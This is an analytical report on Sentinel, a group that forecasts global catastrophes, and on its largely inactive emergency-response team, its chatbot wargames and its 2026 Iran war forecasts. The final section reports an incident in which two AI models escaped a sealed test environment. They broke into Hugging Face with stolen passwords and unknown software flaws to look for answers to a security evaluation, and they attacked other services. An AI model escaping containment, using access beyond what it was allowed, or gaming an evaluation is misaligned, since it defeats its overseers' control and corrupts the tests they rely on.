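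Becker preferred to have one organisation handle monitoring, alarms and response, because he feared that alarms would otherwise go unanswered. On Manifund he cited security operations centres, which both watch for computer intrusions and respond to them. Disaster relief agencies have also connected warnings to action. *The Long Road to Acting Ahead* (Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie and colleagues, 2026) traces the development of early warning systems and of anticipatory action, which means giving help before a disaster arrives, based on a forecast. Intrusions and floods happen often enough for people in these fields to learn which warnings deserve a response, but the global catastrophes that concern Sentinel are too rare for that.

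Sempere and Sur's main reply to the sceptics was that a response team can act sooner if it works closely with the forecasters. It can also recruit as the danger develops, for example by looking for virologists when the forecasters first start to worry about a virus. They acknowledged that the response team was unproven and said they wanted to test it.

Kulveit spent two weeks lobbying others in early 2020, which suggests how much time a team could save. In an epidemic that doubles every four days, infections rise about elevenfold in two weeks. However, Kulveit didn't already have officials waiting for his forecasts. A forecasting group with good contacts might persuade an agency much faster, and the agency could do far more than ten reservists.

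Publishing a warning can also be a response. Sur and Sempere admire *Seeing the Smoke*, an essay in which Jacob Falkovich used his reputation to give readers permission to take COVID seriously. They hope Sentinel can do the same for other dangers. Sentinel would need readers who trust its forecasters, and it could build that readership without reservists.

### Does it need a standing team?

Even if someone should respond to the forecasters' warnings, it may not be necessary to organise a team in advance. VaccinateCA had no reserve to call on and was useful within days. Existing organisations can also change direction quickly. In March 2020 Rethink Priorities moved five researchers to full-time work on COVID. They found no workable opportunities better than their normal work, so only one of them stayed on COVID for another six months. Peter Wildeford, who helped lead Rethink Priorities, cited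 this episode to support emergency capacity. He thought the organisation could serve as a response team for research, and that this would be easier now that it had grown.

A sceptic could be less hopeful, because five capable people were available early in the pandemic and most of them soon went back to other work. Yet Epidemic Forecasting had more requests than it could handle that year. The difference may be that it had forecasts and a model to offer, while Rethink Priorities was still looking for a project. If so, having staff available is not enough, and a reserve should spend quiet periods preparing things people will want in a crisis.

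For some dangers, it is unclear what the team could prepare. Leech's doubts about influencing great powers matter a lot for Sentinel because Samotsvety ranked war first among the dangers. Reservists might still help people leave a war zone or find supplies, but they probably could not stop the war. Charles He, another commenter on the ALERT proposal, argued that nobody had a good idea what an emergency team for AI would do, and that it would end up similar to existing AI policy groups. Sentinel's later plan for detecting AI persuasion is at least a partial answer to him.

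Julia Wise's own attempt also gives a reason to have a reserve, despite her worry about wasting people's time. She had struggled to find researchers, which would be much easier with a list of people who had already agreed to help. She hoped that ALERT would succeed.

A list of volunteers is cheap to keep, especially if nobody pays them until a crisis, but trust takes more work to build. Peter Slattery, who had proposed something similar, wondered whether ALERT's institution should lie dormant, since it could use the time between crises to build relationships with other institutions. Another commenter suggested that the team train other organisations to put together their own emergency teams. That might be a better use of its time than waiting, because a health ministry or a large charity already has the money and authority that reservists lack.

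### Sentinel's estimate of its own impact

Sur and Sempere estimate that a fully funded Sentinel would avert 3.5 basis points of existential risk, with a range from 0.4 to 11. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so their central estimate is about a 1 in 2,900 chance that Sentinel's work prevents an existential catastrophe. The full budget is roughly $1.6 million, so each basis point would cost about $460,000.

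They compare this with a benchmark of $20 million per basis point of existential risk prevented. If the world has $20 billion to spend on preventing a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, it can afford $2 billion for each percentage point, or 100 basis points. By this standard, any work that reduces the risk for less is worth funding.

| Sentinel's estimate | Risk averted (basis points) | Cost per basis point | Compared with the $20 million yardstick |
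|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 0.4 | $4 million | 5 times cheaper |
| Central | 3.5 | about $460,000 | about 44 times cheaper |
| High | 11 | about $145,000 | about 138 times cheaper |

Even the low estimate passes easily, but the founders made all three estimates themselves. They published their model so that readers could change the assumptions, and they warned that the result might be too optimistic. They also noted that the model leaves out some benefits, such as what other projects could learn from Sentinel's experience.

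The central estimate would have to be about 44 times too high before Sentinel failed the test. Sentinel can avert a catastrophe only if a suitable danger arises, the forecasters notice it in time, and someone then manages to stop it, and errors in estimating these three probabilities multiply. If the founders' guesses were each three and a half times too high, the overall estimate would be about 43 times too high, nearly enough for Sentinel to fail. The probability of stopping the danger is especially hard to judge, because Sentinel has never averted a global catastrophe.

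The estimate also covers the whole organisation, including the forecasters, the software and the newsletter, so it doesn't measure the value of the response team alone. Sur and Sempere believe that "a big chunk of our impact" depends on how people use the forecasts once Sentinel has detected a large catastrophe. If they are right, leaving out the four unfunded response projects would save about a quarter of the money but could lose much more than a quarter of the benefit.

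## What exercises and real crises have shown so far

Sentinel's response team has had at least one trial run on a real event, "the Iran attacks on Israel", according to a progress note by Sempere on Manifund. He probably meant the attack in April 2024. Iran also attacked Israel directly that October, but Sempere wrote the note before he applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Sentinel had the fund's money by July.

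Sempere didn't say what the reservists did, how many took part or how quickly they assembled, and no other public account has turned up. The trial followed his original plan to practice on smaller real events. Such practice could show whether people respond when called and whether they then find anything useful to do, but outsiders can't learn either from this trial without those details.

In the same note, Sempere wrote that the foresight team was "going great" and that the response team was going well, "but less so". He was much more confident that Sentinel could detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan two weeks or a few days ahead than that it could "do anything about it". He put improving the response team first among his next steps and asked readers to introduce him to possible members.

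He was writing for donors, which makes the admission more credible. But he was judging a very young team, with about five reservists that March. Taiwan is also a hard example, and Leech had already doubted that outsiders could do much about conflicts between great powers.

The forecasters have kept watching Taiwan. In early March 2026, 2 Chinese military aircraft flew near the island in ten days, down from 86 in the same period a year earlier. The forecasters put the chance of a full-scale invasion before July at 0.5%, Sempere reported in that week's brief, though some people online took the drop in flights as a sign of an imminent attack. Sentinel has published no comparable work on what its reservists would do if that probability rose.

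### Wargames with a chatbot

By January 2025 the founders were developing grim, a bot on the messaging app Telegram that uses language models to run wargames, so that they could practise with less preparation. Sur describes it in *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* (2025). Ordinary wargames take a lot of preparation. The organisers of an existing game about AI had spent about a month of working time on its rules and printed materials, and they had no expert to play the Chinese government. The founders hoped that AI would let them run 5 to 100 times as many serious games, including stranger ones.

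Players join a group chat, receive a scenario and send the bot three kinds of message:

- ACTION: the player tries to do something, which moves the game's clock forward and may fail.
- INFO: the player asks for something they would already know in that situation.
- FEED: the player adds a fact for the game to treat as true.

After each action, a "forecaster" model lists possible outcomes and gives each a weight, and the program picks one at random according to the weights. A "game master" model then works the result into the story. Suppose a player asks a contact at the World Health Organization to look into an unexplained cluster of pneumonia. The forecaster model might give 60% to no reply, 30% to a polite reply that changes nothing and 10% to an official who takes up the matter. Because the draw is random, players sometimes have to deal with an unlikely result, and the same plan can succeed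 in one game and fail in another.

The founders and their guests played as themselves, so they often began by making sure that they and their families were safe. Sur's post therefore advises anyone who hopes to act in a crisis to prepare their household first, with food, water and protective equipment at home, a packed bag, agreed meeting places and some cash. It also advises them to settle any financial plans in advance, so that they don't spend the first hours trading. This is useful advice for a reserve because it costs little to follow, and reservists can't help others while they are still securing basics such as drinking water.

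The games also gave the founders a reason to involve more people early, because guests sometimes knew people the founders could not have reached at short notice. In a game about an outbreak, one guest tried to contact acquaintances at the World Health Organization, the Gates Foundation and CEPI, which funds vaccine development. Players also differed in what they did first. Sempere liked to tweet a warning and build a group around the problem, while Sur preferred to look at what billionaires and heads of state were saying, to work out what they would neglect or make worse.

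Sentinel's founders concluded that public dashboards, such as one on the risk from bird flu, are a cheap way to act without needing permission. They also wrote that they could be "impotent" in events such as the regime changes in Bangladesh and Syria, because they had not made the necessary preparations. Some scenarios made them worry about losing the internet. They briefly discussed "SentinelOS", an operating system they would keep unpublished so that a rogue AI would not know it, but they weren't sure how much effort it deserved.

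A game like this is good at exposing gaps in a plan, but it is much weaker evidence that the plan would work, because a language model generates the rest of the world's reactions. The guest in the outbreak game may know someone at the World Health Organization, but the game can't show whether that person would answer or could change anything. Sur's post doesn't compare the model's odds with what happened in real crises. The founders acknowledged that AI brings its own assumptions to a scenario, though they thought people's assumptions were more rigid. A chat also leaves out much of what makes a call-up difficult, such as leaving a job for two weeks or getting money to the right place in time.

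Ten months later, Sur and Sempere called the wargames "demos" from the start of the year and listed them with their software rather than their emergency response work. They were still looking for money to run drills on real problems.

### Results against the 2024 plan

In 2024 the founders told donors what the response team would do in a year on the smallest of their three budgets. That budget gave emergency response $50,000 before overheads, the same as foresight and nearly a fifth of direct costs. The public record falls well short of the plan:

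| Planned for one year | Public record by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Recruit 20 reservists | Nine members, including both founders |
| Write three reports on real interventions | No report has turned up |
| Train people in high-stakes decisions | The grim wargames, but no training programme has turned up |

Sentinel's website listed nine members of the emergency response team in July 2026, down from ten in August 2024. Demarsh, Nešić and Sapphire were no longer listed, while Josh Jacobson and ALLFED's David Denkenberger had joined. Denkenberger's knowledge of how to feed people after a disaster fills one of the gaps in the 2024 team.

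The missing reports matter more, because they would have shown donors whether the reservists could achieve anything. The founders had said that the reports could cover small interventions if no large emergency occurred, so a lack of catastrophes doesn't explain why the reports are missing. By 15 June 2026, Sentinel's blog had well over 100 posts, mostly weekly summaries, along with analyses of particular dangers such as nuclear war between India and Pakistan. No title mentions an intervention, a drill or an activation, and only the post about grim covers an exercise.

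Some results may be private, since Sempere sends people he knows a weekly project update that may include work Sentinel never published. The plan also assumed that donors would cover the whole $345,800, but Sentinel was running on about $300,000 a year in November 2025.

### The cutback

Sur and Sempere wrote that month that they had "de-emphasized emergency response due to funding constraints", but their choices about spending also played a part. They had about $700,000, enough for more than two years at their current rate, which partly funded their plans for leadership, monitoring software, forecasters, and content and distribution. Emergency response was the only one of the five areas with no money. They were spending about $85,000 a year on forecasters, compared with $50,000 for the whole foresight team in the smallest 2024 budget. Sur had also put a month of full-time work into producing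 podcasts.

Funding the newsletter over the response team was a reasonable choice. The newsletter appeared every week, and 39 readers paid a total of $26,100 a year for it although they could have read it for free. The founders had no similar evidence that anyone valued the response team. But a team without money for drills has little chance to produce that evidence, so it is likely to miss out on funding again.

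By July 2026 Sentinel's website described the organisation as "a foresight team that aims to anticipate large-scale catastrophes". In their appeal the previous November, Sur and Sempere had said that it identified global risks and reacted to them. Sentinel also wrote on the website that it needed a technical employee, forecasters, someone for social media and "potentially" someone to lead emergency response. The founders had wanted to hire for that last job in 2025, and eight months after the appeal they still seemed unsure about it.

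### The Iran war of 2026

Sentinel's forecasters anticipated the war with Iran that began in February 2026. On 23 February they put the chance of an American strike on Iran at 38% by 8 March, 66% by the end of March and 79% by the end of June. An American aircraft carrier had just entered the Mediterranean, and at least 60 fighter jets were parked at a base in Jordan. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, according to SETA's *FEBRUARY 28 2026* (2026).

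In the next brief, Sempere compared the 66% with 20.5% on Polymarket, a prediction market. On Good Judgment Open's version of the Brier score (lower is better), Sentinel's forecast scores 0.23 and Polymarket's 1.26. The forecasters did less well on the exact timing. They gave a 38% chance of a strike by 8 March, which scores 0.77. A single event is weak evidence of general skill, and Sempere made the comparison with Polymarket after he knew the result. Still, anyone who read the brief on 23 February got a much better warning than the market gave.

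No public record has turned up of Sentinel calling up its reservists in those five days or later in the war. The known briefs from late February to late April contain news, analysis and forecasts. The coloured mark in their titles was still green on 23 February and turned yellow on 2 March, after the fighting had begun. If the reservists had waited for the mark to change before getting ready, they would have started too late.

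The founders' example of a response was helping people leave Ukraine before the invasion, and the team could have done something similar here. Iran retaliated against American bases and allied countries, damaging civilian areas of Dubai, and Israel closed its airspace. Five days was long enough to advise travellers to leave the region, and perhaps to buy tickets for some of them. Such advice would have had a downside, because the forecasters thought a strike by 8 March was less likely than not.

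Later forecasts from the same war show how hard it would be to decide when to call up a team from forecasts alone. The forecasters put the chance that the United States would have at least 1,000 troops in Iran before July at 37% on 23 March, 66% on 30 March and 39% on 6 April. If Sentinel had used a threshold of 50%, it would have called people away from their jobs on 30 March and had reason to send them home a week later.

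The war's slower effects left more time to respond. On 16 March the forecasters estimated an 11% chance of attacks on ten or more desalination plants within a month. Within a week Iran was threatening such plants, which much of the Middle East depends on for drinking water. By 20 April the brief included warnings that expensive fuel and fertiliser could leave millions hungry. Denkenberger could help most with food, and a shortage that develops over months gives a small team time to find partners. Searches found no public record of the reservists working on either problem.

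They may have had good reason to stay out. Governments, oil companies and aid agencies were already paying close attention to the war, and ALERT's founders had wanted a high bar for activation. Some of the forecasters also put the chance of anyone using a nuclear weapon in the Middle East that year below 0.1%, and the others put it between 0.1% and 1%. But Sentinel has never published a threshold for activation, so outsiders can't tell whether the war fell short of it or the team was too inactive to respond.

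### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was closer to the dangers Sentinel expected from AI. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Two of OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed test environment. They used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers and look for answers to a security evaluation. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Outwits Its Guardrails* reports that they also attacked four other publicly available services.

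Sentinel's forecasters had considered this kind of event in March, when they gave a 5% chance that an AI system escaping human control would cause more than $100 million in damage during 2026. The break-in alone doesn't show whether 5% was too low, because the forecast was about the amount of damage.

The reservists would have found this case difficult because OpenAI and Hugging Face had the logs, the access and the power to shut things down, and the response team had no listed specialist in computer intrusions in 2024. Outsiders could still have done some of the work that Sentinel calls permissionless, such as collecting reliable information in one place or telling users of the affected services how to protect their accounts.

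There is no known public record that the team did any of this, or that the reservists did anything else in the second half of 2026. Much less is known about what Sentinel published in those months than during the Iran war, so the lack of records is weaker evidence of inactivity than it was then. Sentinel's newsletter may well have covered the break-in, and individual reservists may have helped privately.
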